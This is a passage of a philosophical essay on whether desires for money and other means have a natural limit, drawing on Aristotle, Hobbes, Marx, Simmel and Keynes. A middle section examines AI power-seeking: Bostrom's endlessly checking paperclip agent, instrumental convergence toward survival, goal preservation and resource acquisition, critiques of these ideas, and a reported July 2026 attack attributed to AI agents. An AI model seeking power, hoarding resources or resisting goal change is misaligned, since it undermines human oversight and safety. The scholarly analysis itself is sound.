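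I don't think this objection succeeds. The demand to save all five is satiable in Raz's sense, because a lifeguard who saved five people would have met it completely. It is impossible only because he can't be in two places at once. No number of rescues could satisfy an insatiable demand, whatever his powers. Edward expects someone to draw a subtle distinction of this kind and doubts that it will help, but the difference between an impossible demand and an insatiable one is not very subtle.

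Edward's argument shows that Raz needs a reason for his claim other than the rule that we ought to do only what we can. The claim is sweeping, and Raz admits that he can support it only by showing that one popular candidate for a fundamental principle is satiable and diminishing, which leaves the others open. The rescuer who thinks that the thousandth life matters as much as the first may say that her work would be complete if nobody were in danger. But if she also thinks it would be good to have ever more happy people, her end is not satiable.

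### Choosing what is good enough

Even if an end always offers something more to gain, a sensible person might not have to go on pursuing it. *Satisficing* means choosing an option because it is good enough, not because it is the best. In one sense this is uncontroversial. A woman selling her house may accept a good offer because waiting for a better one would take months. She is taking the time and effort of searching into account, as Nora does when she leaves the twenty-fourth log. A *maximiser*, an agent who always prefers the option with more of what he values, however small the gain, could do the same.

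The philosopher Michael Slote made the bolder claim that a person may rationally turn down a better option even when taking it has no drawback. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), he imagines someone at work in the middle of the afternoon, neither hungry nor completely full, with a refrigerator of free snacks beside her desk. She would enjoy one, but Slote thinks she can decline without being irrational because she is fine as she is, even if she isn't worried about her weight or her dinner. She is moderate in her desires, and she doesn't have to justify her moderation as a way of getting more pleasure in the long run.

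The example is persuasive, but a maximiser will look for hidden drawbacks to taking the snack, such as the bother of getting up or a mild dislike of feeling greedy. If there are any, the case is the same as the house sale. It is harder to explain why she leaves the snack if there are none.

Satisficing has met more resistance as an account of morality. Satisficing consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its outcome is good enough. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulates several versions and argues that they all allow people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. For example, if saving three of five swimmers counts as good enough, a lifeguard who has saved three may wave away a boat that is coming for the other two. This is a terrible result, and Bradley argues that appealing to personal sacrifice does not avoid it.

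Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, agrees that this is perhaps the view's greatest problem and proposes a version that measures effort instead of outcomes. On this version, a person has to exert only so much willpower, but within that limit she should do the best she can. Waving the boat away takes at least as much effort as letting it come, so the lifeguard may not do it. This version seems to me much better, but it also moves the limit from the amount of good to the amount of effort.

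None of this adds a stopping point to an end that lacks one. The worker beside the refrigerator would still enjoy the snack, and the two remaining swimmers are still worth saving. Satisficing shows at most that having a reason to get more doesn't always require someone to get more. This weakens premise 3 if we read it as a prediction about what people will do, because someone can value an open-ended quantity for its own sake and still be content with a fair amount of it.

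In one kind of case, even a maximiser seems to need this permission. If someone offers Otto, once only, any number of free logs he names, no choice is best, because a larger number would always have been better. Some philosophers conclude that he cannot avoid choosing irrationally. Many others think that he may settle for some very high number, which seems more sensible, since he would never get any logs if he kept looking for a better number.

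### Activities that cannot be finished

So far I have treated every end as an amount of something or as a state to reach. In *The Midlife Crisis*, Setiya (2014) describes ends that are neither. He calls an activity *telic*, from the Greek *telos* (end), if it has a point at which it is finished. Telic activities include walking home, writing an essay and getting a promotion. *Atelic* activities include going for a walk with no destination, spending time with friends, studying philosophy and living a decent life. People can stop doing these things, and eventually they will, but they can't complete them.

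Setiya finds what may be the same contrast in a difficult passage of the *Metaphysics*, where Aristotle says that someone who is learning a thing has not yet learned it, but someone who is seeing has already seen. An atelic activity, such as being out for a walk, is as fully present now as it will ever be.

This changes what it means for an end to have no stopping point. Premise 3 seems true of a walk or a friendship, since nothing in either marks the point where it is complete. But the woman on the walk can have what she wants without walking further than yesterday or taking more walks than her neighbour. Her end is inexhaustible, but she doesn't accumulate it, so her reason to carry on is not a reason to get more.

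Health is somewhat like this too. As Setiya notes, the philosopher Sebastian Rödl counts it as an "infinite end", although it is a state and not an activity. A doctor's concern for her patient's health does not end when he recovers, because he may fall ill again. This may be the best way to read Aristotle's remark that medicine pursues health without limit. The pursuit can go on indefinitely while the amount of health the doctor aims at stays the same.

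While Aristotle complains of people whose pursuit never ends, Setiya worries about people whose pursuits always do. He describes a scientist who cares about discovery for its own sake. She solves a problem, leaves it behind and starts on another. Each project is worthwhile, but the succession of them comes to seem empty, and even a final theory would not help, because she would then have nothing to do. Setiya compares her way of life to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye", since succeeding at a telic end removes it from one's life.

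Setiya's remedy is to invest more in atelic ends. The scientist should solve problems partly in order to be doing science. Telic ends may still have value of their own, though Setiya is inclined to say, "with some anxiety and much self-doubt", that in an ideal life we could treat telic activities purely as means. He concedes that the remedy can't be complete, because nobody can do philosophy without reading a particular book or working through a particular problem.

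Finishing things may not be as self-defeating as Setiya suggests. The Channel swimmer might be glad for the rest of her life that she did it. Setiya answers that looking back on an achievement with pleasure is itself atelic. That is fair, but it also means that a completed end can go on mattering to the person who completed it.

Martin's case is hard to classify in these terms. Each sum he aims at is a telic end, and when he reaches it he needs another. His larger aim of having ever more money has no final point, so it resembles an atelic end. But unlike the woman on the walk, he does not already have what he wants, because there is always a larger sum ahead of him. If the structure of his aim is flawed, and not just its object, I think the flaw is most likely this combination of never being able to finish and never having what he wants.

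### Two ways of never having enough

Aquinas came close to this thought in another article of the *Summa Theologiae*, *Whether man's happiness consists in wealth?*, where he considers an argument that happiness consists in wealth because the desire for wealth is limitless. On this argument, the desire for the highest good never fails, so it seems to be infinite, and no desire is more obviously infinite than the desire for riches, since a covetous man is never satisfied with them.

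The argument is bad, but Aquinas believes that people rightly desire God without limit, so he can't answer it by saying that limitless desire is always a fault. He replies that the desires for God and for riches are infinite in different ways. The more perfectly someone possesses the highest good, the better he knows it, and so the more he loves it and the less he cares for other things. But when we have riches or other temporal goods, we despise them and look for others, because having them makes us realise how insufficient they are.

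A reader who does not share Aquinas's theology can still use the distinction. Some people who study a subject for forty years love it more at the end because they understand it better, and they would gladly study it for another forty. They never have enough of it, but few people would call this a misfortune. Wanting the next thing because the last one disappointed you is quite different.

Aquinas may not have described the lover of money correctly. A blog post, *Aquinas on the two forms of the infinitude of desire* (2014), objects that a wealthy miser wants more riches and does not come to despise them and want something else. The post suggests that Aquinas may have been thinking of how people move back and forth among finite goods, from money to sex to fame and back to money, without really giving up any of them. Or perhaps the important contrast is that we find the highest good sufficient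 once we possess it, but not the others.

The second suggestion can be adapted to fit the miser, who may despise the sum he has, though not money itself. A hundred thousand seemed like a lot when he had ten thousand, but now that he has it, he thinks only of a million. On this reading, the "others" he looks for are other sums. I am not sure that Aquinas meant this, since he is speaking of temporal goods in general, but it preserves his point that possession brings disappointment.

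Even so, the disappointment does not follow from the structure of the desire. Aquinas recognised this when he said that people can delight in each gain. A man could want ever more money and enjoy every pound he already had, just as a gardener can be happy with her garden and still want a bigger one. If Martin is like that, Aquinas's complaint does not apply to him.

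## When a means has no limit either

According to the first two premises of the four-step argument, a person who wants something as a means wants the amount her end requires, and this amount is finite. Both premises are true of Ruth, but her end is unusually convenient because it has a known price, she can tell when she has paid it, and nobody is trying to take it from her. If any of these facts changed, she might want more and more money without wanting it for its own sake.

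### Endless enjoyment

The simplest exception is Aristotle's own pleasure-seekers, who want wealth to excess because they want enjoyment to excess. They seem to want money only as a means rather than for its own sake, since Aristotle says that if they cannot supply their pleasures by making money, they try other arts.

Premise 1 is true of these people but premise 2 is not, because no finite amount of money would buy all the enjoyment they want.

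An unlimited end does not make every means to it unlimited. A smith who wanted to make horseshoes forever would always want more iron, but he would have no use for a fourth hammer, except to replace a worn one. Similarly, once the pleasure-seeker has more wine than he can drink, another cellar adds nothing to his enjoyment, however much enjoyment he wants. Aristotle was right that the hammers have a limit, but that limit comes from how smiths use them, whether or not the work ever ends.

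### Power after power

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes attributes to all mankind a restless desire for "power after power" that ends only in death. This is a desire for a means, since chapter 10 defines a man's power as his present means of obtaining some future good. Hobbes adds that the cause is not always greed. A man might be content with moderate power, but "he cannot assure the power and means to live well, which he hath present", without acquiring more.

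Suppose two neighbouring villages each want only to keep their harvest, and each is safe only if it has more guards than the other. One village hires five guards, so the other hires six, and the first then needs seven. Neither values guards for their own sake, and either would dismiss all of its guards if the other village moved away.

At any given moment, a village needs a finite number of guards, one more than its neighbour has, so in that sense premise 2 is still true. But the harvest doesn't determine that number, and when one village reaches its number, the other needs more. Each village needs to be stronger than the other, and they can't both be, so no pair of numbers would satisfy them both. If equal numbers were enough for safety, perhaps because both villages had good walls, they could stop at five each.

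In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others would be glad to live within modest bounds, but they would not survive for long if they only defended what they had. So a few people who love power, or even the suspicion that there are some, can make everyone else pursue it as if they loved it too.

The villages eventually stop adding guards because of the cost. If a harvest is worth 100 and a guard costs 5, a village with twenty guards has spent the whole harvest on protecting it. Before that point, the villagers will give up or look for another arrangement. Hobbes proposed a sovereign strong enough to protect both villages, after which they may need no guards at all. The sovereign restores the limit without changing what anyone wants. Aristotle traced unlimited acquisition to a mistaken idea of the good life,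 but the villagers have made no mistake about their ends.

### One million paperclips

Even without rivals, a person may be unsure whether she has achieved her end. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an artificial agent whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. This end is limited, since making one extra paperclip would mean failure. But a sensible agent would never be completely certain that it had counted correctly. Bostrom argues that it would therefore keep counting and inspecting to reduce even the smallest chance of error.

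To see how much checking this justifies, suppose success is worth 1,000 to the agent and failure nothing. After the first count, the chance of an error is 1 per cent, so the expected loss is 10. Each further check halves the remaining chance of error.

| Checks made | Chance of error | Expected loss | Value of the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | |
| 1 | 0.5% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
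| 3 | 0.125% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.625 | 0.625 |

If each check subtracts 1 from the agent's total, the agent should make three checks and skip the fourth, which is worth only 0.625. If checks subtract nothing, a maximiser never stops, because the *n*th check is worth 10/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Yet the endless checks after the third are together worth only 1.25.

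Even a small loss from each check therefore greatly limits how many checks the agent should make. Raising the value of success from a thousand to a million justifies only ten more checks, thirteen instead of three. The danger in Bostrom's example comes from an agent that loses nothing by checking further. A human clerk stops counting because she wants to go home, but an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips has nothing else it wants to do. Using electricity matters to it only if that makes success less likely.

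In the model, every check halves the chance of error. This is optimistic, because a faulty counter may give the same wrong answer a hundred times. The agent would soon need different instruments, and then perhaps instruments for testing those, so a modest goal could come to require a great deal of material.

A designer might instead tell the agent to be 99.9 per cent sure of having made a million paperclips. The agent would pass that mark at the fourth check and have no reason to make a fifth. This works by replacing an end the agent can never be certain of achieving with one it can achieve.

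Premise 1 is harder to assess here than in the other cases. If the first count was right, the end called for no further checks. But the agent doesn't know that, and it can act only on what it believes. Similarly, the man who stores grain against famine may already have all he will ever need without knowing it. "The amount the end calls for" is clear only when someone knows what the end will require, and Aristotle mostly assumes this knowledge in his examples of smiths and doctors.

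### Instrumental convergence

A bridle is useful for very few ends, while some other means are useful for nearly all ends. Hobbes thought people's desires follow one another without ever ending in a highest good. A person who doesn't know what she will want next year can still expect that being alive and having some power will help her get it.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different ends will tend to pursue many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for a version of it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it further. The means Bostrom lists are survival, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He also holds the *orthogonality thesis*, that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Together, the two theses imply that we might predict some of what a superintelligent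 agent would do without knowing its final goal.

The explainer *instrumental convergence* applies similar reasoning to aliens. If we found a huge machine strung with superconducting cables, we could infer without knowing its purpose that an advanced civilisation had built it, because so many different purposes would lead to building such a machine.

The thesis is about which means agents will want, and it does not follow that they will want them without limit. Bostrom makes this further claim about an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. In a passage Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Convergence?*, Bostrom says this agent would often have reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to eliminate potential threats. The agent resembles Aristotle's pleasure-seekers because the decimals of pi never end, and its situation also resembles that of a Hobbesian village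 because human beings might interfere with it.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that several arguments and case studies strongly suggest self-preservation and power-seeking will emerge "no matter the initial goal". *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) conjectures more narrowly that powerful agents will almost always try to disempower others if their objectives are certain, open-ended and always better satisfied by more, because somebody is likely to work against nearly any very specific objective. This is Hobbes's argument applied to an agent with an insatiable end.

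According to a companion conjecture, agents that are uncertain about their objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. Uncertainty had the opposite effect in the paperclip case, but Bostrom's agent knows exactly what it wants and is uncertain only about whether it has achieved it.

### Useful to have, but worth getting?

Gallow argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that resources would be useful to the claim that an agent would pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, it has no reason to improve its own mind or hoard resources first, because that would delay the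 milk.

Some people reply that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about what the agent wants. The orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out such assumptions. For example, an agent absorbed in calculating pi might dislike spending even a minute on anything else.

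Gallow also objects to making the thesis true by definition. If "power" means an ability to achieve one's ends without any downside, then power is useful to everyone, but so are birthday candles that have no downside.

He then tests the thesis with a mathematical model. He assigns a score to each way the world could be, with higher scores for worlds the agent wants more. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's desires, he draws the scores at random. No world scores higher on average than any other, high and low scores are equally likely, and knowing one world's score doesn't help predict another's.

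Given any two options, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either, even if only one would bring it great resources. With three options it has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each, and with four at least 12.5 per cent. But Gallow finds three biases, at least under some further assumptions.

The agent favours options that leave less to chance. The value of an option with one certain outcome is the value of that outcome, which may be very high or very low. The value of a gamble is an average over many outcomes, so it is usually closer to the middle. With three or more options, the certain one therefore comes out best more often, and also worst more often.

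The agent also tends to keep its present desires, because if it changed them, its future self might choose something it does not now want. This tendency supports one item on Bostrom's list.

An agent that can commit to a plan favours choices that leave it more choices later. Suppose it is offered one prize a day for a hundred days, and taking a prize ends the game. Of the hundred plans that end with a prize, ninety-nine begin by waiting, so an agent with random desires will almost certainly wait on the first day.

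None of these biases is towards resources or survival as such. An agent that improves its own mind may even leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what it would choose afterwards. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

This is a good argument against the claim that agents will seek resources no matter what they want. It applies less to agents with recognisable goals. An agent that wants paperclips scores worlds with more paperclips above similar worlds with fewer, a pattern that Gallow's random scores almost never follow. A random desire is hardly ever a desire for *more* of anything, and the pleasure-seekers and the pi-calculator wanted resources without limit because they wanted more of something. Gallow notes that an agent trained for a task may well come to want to perform it, but he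 sets this aside because he is granting Bostrom's assumptions.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes this as the main lesson. It presents its objections as an extension of Gallow's and says that arguments for power-seeking may need substantive assumptions about how an artificial agent works as well as what it wants. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of language models trained by reinforcement learning, also treats convergence as conditional. It holds that the philosophical criticisms leave the safety concern in place but change what defenders of the thesis have to show with evidence.

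The most direct defence is *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). It models choices as a finite decision tree and allows the agent any preferences over the final outcomes. It defines three versions of instrumental convergence, of varying strength, and concludes that there is something importantly right about the claim that power is a convergent goal. But according to the paper, such results should predict behaviour better when agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense in light of Gallow's billionaire. A modest increase in power may not be worth the trouble, but an agent that could bring about any outcome could get its favourite, whatever that was.

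### Keeping goals and promoting them

Gallow's result about desires is also disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that gives up its goal does not fail to take a means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the old one. If so, rationality about means would never require an agent to preserve its goals. That seems right about a goal that fades by itself. It is less convincing if someone offers the agent a pill today that will remove its goal tomorrow, since the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to take the pill.

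Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On one view, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. The paperclip agent's fiftieth check would then promote its goal, though it raises the chance of success by less than one part in 100 trillion. If an agent had reason to do whatever promoted its goal in this sense, and no reason to do anything else, it would never finish checking. A person can accept that the fiftieth check promotes the goal and still deny that so small a gain is worth any trouble.

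Arepo (2026) criticises the thesis more broadly in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Arepo argues that the thesis is a prediction made before there was any evidence, that such predictions have rarely succeeded, and that the thesis's definition is probably too unclear to repair. Arepo also criticises using the thesis to explain particular events, such as the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI attributed to its own agents.

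Arepo has a point about the way people often state the thesis, because "useful for a wide range of goals" doesn't specify which goals count or how useful the means must be. But this vagueness does not make the thesis incoherent. Gallow found one precise version mostly false, and the 2025 defence argues that others are at least partly right. Arepo, who disclaims expertise and calls the post a work in progress, makes a stronger case when asking for frameworks that would make better predictions.

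### Bricks for a house

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) uses Aristotle to explain why an artificial agent might seek resources that nobody told it to seek. In the *Physics*, Aristotle distinguishes what is necessary without qualification from what is necessary *if* a certain end is to be achieved. Scholars call the second kind *hypothetical necessity*. Nothing in the nature of bricks requires them to form a house, but if there is to be a house, there must be bricks or something like them.

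Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts, with ends that people impose on them. Those ends make certain conditions necessary. A bed, for example, must be stable and roughly level because people will sleep on it. If designers reward a system for planning far ahead and then deploy it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary in the same way, even though nobody intended it and the system is not malfunctioning.

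He allows that other cases may be accidents. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to the market for another purpose and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, a system's training, a user's request and the surrounding infrastructure might together produce behaviour that looks like pursuing resources but does not follow from the system's end.

Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals because they cannot eliminate them like bugs in a program. He suggests, among other things, shortening the period over which a system plans, since survival and extra resources are less useful for a task that will soon be over. Gallow's example of an errand for milk illustrates this.

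Some material is necessary to build a house, but few goals strictly require *more* resources than an agent already has. Gallow's objection applies to the many cases where extra resources would merely help.

Hypothetical necessity also supports Aristotle's belief in a limit. If a house of a certain size requires 8,000 bricks, the end that makes the bricks necessary also determines how many are enough. Fourie's account can explain why an agent would acquire resources, but explaining why it would never have enough requires an additional fact, such as that the city is never finished, that a neighbour steals bricks or that the builder can't be sure the walls will hold.

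### When the end does set a limit

Wanting something as a means guarantees a stopping point only if three conditions hold. It must be possible to satisfy the end fully, the person must be able to secure that end, and getting more of the means must require her to give up something she cares about. Securing an end includes keeping it and knowing that one has it. The villages and the paperclip agent could not secure their ends in this sense.

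Cost differs from the other two conditions because it can give an agent a reason to refuse more. If Ruth's end is satiable and secure, her aim gives her no reason to take free money beyond 2,000 a month, but no reason to refuse it either, and an agent with nothing else to do might go on collecting. Where an end is insatiable or insecure, cost may be the only thing that stops anyone. But a pleasure-seeker would carry on if his money always bought more enjoyment than he gave up to earn it.

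Premise 2 is therefore true of many ordinary means, but not of all means. This also weakens the contrast between Ruth and Martin. Suppose that flats in Ruth's city are scarce and go to whoever can pay the most. When the other tenants get a pay rise, she needs one too, and when she gets hers, so do they. She might end up working as many hours as Martin for as many years. But if she had a secure lease at a fixed rent, she could go home at five, while Martin would still be working.

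## Why money is the standard example

Aristotle and Aquinas both used money as their example, and later writers have followed them, even though Aquinas thought the four-step argument applied to every object of desire, which would include Otto's firewood as well as Martin's wages. Money suits the argument because it lacks several features that limit how much of other things people want, even when they want those things for their own sake.

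### What money lacks

Martin can never complete a collection of pounds, because one pound is exactly as good as another. A stamp collector who wants every stamp her country issued in 1935, for no further reason, can finish. If there were forty, she is done when she has all forty, and a duplicate adds nothing to the set. A coin collector can also finish, but only because he treats a penny from 1911 as different from a penny from 1912, which means he is not treating them as money.

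The contrast depends on what the collector wants. The German sociologist Simmel, in *Philosophy of money*, describes people who pile up precious objects just to have them, without enjoying them or even caring about them. A stamp collector of this kind would be in Martin's position, at least until there were no more stamps to buy.

Money is also as useful at one time as at another, so its owner never has to use it by a certain time. Simmel compares fish caught in summer, which can be eaten today but not next week, with furs for the winter, which aren't useful until the weather turns cold. Even a man who wanted fish for their own sake would soon have a reason to stop fishing, because the extra fish would spoil.

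Money is also easy to divide. Simmel mentions a traveller's report that traders in Abyssinia in 1882 accepted only one large coin, the Maria Theresa taler, so anyone who wanted half a taler's worth of barley had to take other goods for the rest. Where small coins exist, a person can always have slightly more money than he has now. Many people stop at one house because buying a second is a large step, whereas they can add to their money a pound at a time.

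Finally, money has no use except exchange. Aristotle reports the view that coins are a mere convention, worthless if people adopt something else in their place. A log will burn whatever people think of it, and the size of a stove helps to determine how many logs are enough. But if Martin ignores what money buys, nothing about the money itself determines how much he should have. Thakkar adds that coins are comparatively easy to transfer, store and measure, which is why the practice of making property an end in itself developed fully only with coinage.

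Land shows how much these properties matter. According to Simmel, people first wanted land for what it yielded, but in ancient Greece and the Middle Ages they also came to value owning it for its own sake. Families made sacrifices to keep land when other property would have been just as useful, and at the height of Greek civilisation selling it was an offence against one's ancestors and children. Such a landowner has turned a means into an end, as the four-step argument describes, but he does not want land without limit. He wants his family's fields, and a larger estate elsewhere would not replace them.

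### Midas

In the fable, Midas prays for gold and everything set before him turns into it. Aristotle asks how something can be wealth if a man can have plenty of it and still starve. Thakkar reads the story as an illustration of the difference between money and genuine wealth. Midas's gold can't support a good life because it can't buy him bread that he can eat.

A person can have money without being able to get what it usually buys. Midas starves because of his magic touch, and most rich people can buy food, but even without magic, a banker in a besieged town with no bread left would be in much the same position. Wealth is therefore not simply a quantity of coin. This does not show that the desire for money has no limit, or that money is useless where there is bread for sale.

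Midas also creates a difficulty for Martin, who wants money as his only end. If Midas wanted gold in the same way, he got what he wanted, and his hunger mattered to him only because starving would stop him from acquiring more. So even someone who cares only about money needs some of the things it buys, such as food.

### Corn, clothes and cotton

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx makes the comparison between the farmer and the trader more exact, and he quotes Aristotle's discussion at length in a footnote. He uses C for a commodity and M for money. A peasant who sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money follows the circuit C–M–C. Once he has the clothes, the £3 belongs to the clothes merchant and the transaction is over. If he sells more corn later, that is a new transaction to meet a new want. His purpose is consumption, which lies outside buying and selling and limits how much he buys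 and sells.

A merchant who buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and resells it follows the circuit M–C–M (money–commodity–money). Selling it for £100 would be pointless, since he could have kept his money and avoided the risk. A peasant who sells corn to buy clothes gains even if the two are worth the same, because they are different kinds of goods. Two sums of money can differ only in amount, so the merchant needs to sell for more than he paid, perhaps £110. Marx writes this circuit as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment.

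The merchant now has £110. His original £100 and the £10 gain have merged into a single sum, which is still a limited amount of money, as the £100 was. Marx concludes that the merchant has "just the same inducement" to increase it. It will not grow if he spends it or locks it away. At 10 per cent a round, he would have £121 after the second round and about £1,083 after the twenty-fifth, and he would still have the same reason to seek more as he had with £100.

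This follows only if the merchant aims at increasing the sum, a condition Marx states himself. The circuit alone does not show the merchant's aim. He might buy and sell cotton to raise £10 for his daughter's wedding and then stop, in which case his M–C–M′ is one stage in a longer transaction that ends in consumption. Marx would say this man is not acting as a capitalist, because Marx reserves that word for an owner whose sole motive is to acquire ever more wealth. So the second circuit describes well what pursuing money as an end is like, but it does not establish that people who trade for profit pursue it that way.

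Marx says that the miser and the capitalist share this boundless aim but pursue it differently. The miser tries to keep his money out of circulation, while the capitalist repeatedly puts it back in to get more out. Marx therefore calls the miser "a capitalist gone mad" and the capitalist "a rational miser". Martin would be a miser if he kept his savings in a box and a capitalist if he bought shares with them. The capitalist is rational only in his choice of means, because being better than the miser at getting what they both want doesn't give him a reason to want it.

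The capitalist's method also depends on people being able to use money to make more money. Otto's hundredth log does not help him find the next one, and collecting may get harder as the pile grows. Money can get easier to accumulate the more of it someone has. Martin's first £5,000 in savings might take him a year of extra shifts. If he ever has £100,000 and invests it at 5 per cent, the next £5,000 will take him almost no work. A large fortune can grow while its owner gives up very little, so the sacrifice involved may never make him stop.

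### The tailor's bill

The economist Keynes (1930) gives an example of this kind of growth in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. In 1580 Francis Drake brought home treasure he had stolen from Spain, and Queen Elizabeth invested about £40,000 of her share. Keynes reckoned that every £1 Drake brought back had become £100,000 by 1930.

Keynes also retells a scene from Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno*. A tailor comes to collect £2,000 from a professor, who offers him £4,000 if he will wait another year. The tailor agrees. After he leaves, the professor tells the children that he will never have to pay, because the tailor will keep doubling the bill until he dies.

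Even if Carroll's tailor wants money only to spend it, he has a good reason to wait each year, because waiting will double the amount. But if he always acts on that reason, he gets nothing. Like Otto naming a number of free logs, he has no best choice, because taking the money a year later would always get him more. A limited purpose would protect him. If he needed £2,000 for a new roof and wanted nothing else, he would take the money instead of waiting.

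Keynes uses the story to mock what he calls "purposiveness", which is caring more about the remote results of an action than about its own quality or immediate effects. The purposive man does not love his cat but only its kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. Keynes separates the love of money as a possession from the love of money as a means to "the enjoyments and realities of life", and calls the first "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He thought society honoured it only because it helped build capital. He predicted that within a hundred years people in progressive countries would be four to eight times better off and could then stop admiring avarice.

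Keynes saw avarice as a means that society would need only until it had enough capital. He expected many people to go on pursuing wealth blindly after that, though nobody would have to applaud them any more.

His two complaints are about different people. The man with the kittens never reaches anything he values for itself, so he is a case of the endless series of means that Aristotle said would make desire empty. A man who loves money as a possession already has some of what he values for itself, and he may look at today's balance with real pleasure even though he wants more. The joke about kittens doesn't apply to him, and calling his attitude a disease assumes that money is not worth having as an end. Thakkar's reconstruction of Aristotle at least offers a reason for that assumption.

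### The purest tool

Simmel asks why money, of all means, so often becomes an end, and he begins with tools. A gardener makes or buys a hoe for a particular job, but the hoe outlasts that job and is useful for other jobs. The more uses a tool has, the less connected it is to any one of them. Money is the extreme case because it has no connection to any specific purpose and can serve almost all of them, so Simmel calls it an absolute means.

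A sum of money is worth more to its owner than any single thing she could buy with it, because she can still choose what to buy and when. With £500 she can have a violin or a holiday, this year or next. Simmel regards this freedom to choose as a bonus on top of the violin's value, and she loses the bonus when she buys the violin. Someone who thought only about what he might buy could therefore find every purchase disappointing and never buy anything. But the freedom to choose is useful only to someone who may one day use it, so it doesn't justify a miser's decision never to spend.

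The second part of the explanation is that people usually work best when they concentrate on the next step rather than the distant goal. Treating a means as if it were the end is therefore often the most effective way to reach the end. As life becomes more complicated, the number of steps grows, and Simmel thinks people may lose sight of the goal altogether. Money is a step towards so many goals that people spend much of their lives concentrating on it, and the more things they can buy with it, the more they crave it. The purest means thus becomes the most complete end. Money does not remind people of any particular purpose, as a spade reminds them of digging.

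Simmel goes too far when he says that money has become the absolute purpose of most people, since most people spend what they earn. He supports this claim with history and observation but no measurements. He does recognise that societies differ. He says that the ancient Greeks used money mainly for consumption, while modern people use it mainly for production, and that a passion for money that is normal in one economy would count as greed in another.

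Simmel also gives a reason to doubt that a love of money will stay in balance with a person's other ends. He thinks that once money is an end, it tends to reduce the others to means. If the woman who loves money, her children and the cello can sell her instrument for £8,000 and buy another whenever she likes, treating it as irreplaceable may start to seem foolish. This is a real danger for the cello but less of one for the children, because she can't sell their childhood and buy it back later.

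Simmel comes close to contradicting Aquinas about disappointment. Aquinas held that people who get riches come to despise them. Simmel agrees about those who expect money to make them happy, because once they have it they find it is only a means. But most objects disappoint people by turning out to have qualities nobody expected, and money has no qualities to discover. Somebody who wants nothing from money except to own it is therefore safe from disappointment. Simmel says such a miser loves money as people might love someone they admire, whose mere existence makes them happy.

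### Other reasons to keep accumulating

A rich woman who keeps getting richer doesn't necessarily want money for itself. She may want security, and no sum may be large enough to make her feel safe. There are at least four other explanations.

She may want to leave money to her heirs. Keynes says it will be reasonable to accumulate for others after it has stopped being reasonable for oneself. Her aim has a limit if she wants to buy each of her two children a house, but not if she wants to provide for all her descendants. Simmel doubts that misers usually have heirs in mind, because they become less willing to part with anything as they age. This is some evidence against the explanation, though an old man who fears a long illness would also hold on to his money.

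Or she may want status. Keynes divides human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they can satisfy only by being superior to their neighbours. He thought the absolute needs might soon be met, but the relative ones might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level. This rivalry is like the one between Hobbes's villages, except that the villagers wanted only to be safe.

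A desire for power over other people is harder to distinguish from a desire for money itself. Money gives its owner power only over those who need it, so as others grow richer, she needs more of it to get them to do what she wants. But a person can have power, like money, without using it. Simmel explains avarice in old age, when other pleasures have faded, as a will to power, though the miser never uses the power. If he is right, some misers want money as a means to power and want the power for its own sake.

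Competition can also force a firm to grow even if its owner doesn't want it to. Suppose two bakers each make loaves for £1 and sell them for £1.10. One buys an oven that cuts the cost to 80p and lowers his price to 95p. The other has to match that price and now loses money on every loaf, so he has to borrow for an oven of his own and then sell more bread to repay the loan. He may wish both shops had stayed as they were. Competition explains why he reinvests his profits, but not why he would want a private fortune, and it applies only as long as he wants to remain a baker. In Marx's chapter on the two circuits, the endlessness comes from the aim of increasing a sum of money, not from the pressure of rivals.

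The rough test for telling a means from an end can help distinguish these explanations, because each implies that a different change would remove the reason to get more money.

| Why she accumulates | What would remove her reason to get more |
|---|---|
| Security | A guarantee against every loss she fears |
| Bequests | Heirs who already have all she wants for them |
| Status | A permanent lead over her rivals |
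| Power over others | Another way of getting people to do what she wants |
| Competition | Protection from rival firms |
| Money for its own sake | Nothing, unless she comes to want something else |

Few of these changes ever happen, which is one reason motives are hard to establish in practice. A person can also have several motives at once.

### Does money stop being useful?

All the explanations except the last treat money as a means. Aristotle's claim that money has a limit as a means would have some direct support if money stopped doing people any good beyond a certain income. For about a decade, many people believed researchers had found such an income.

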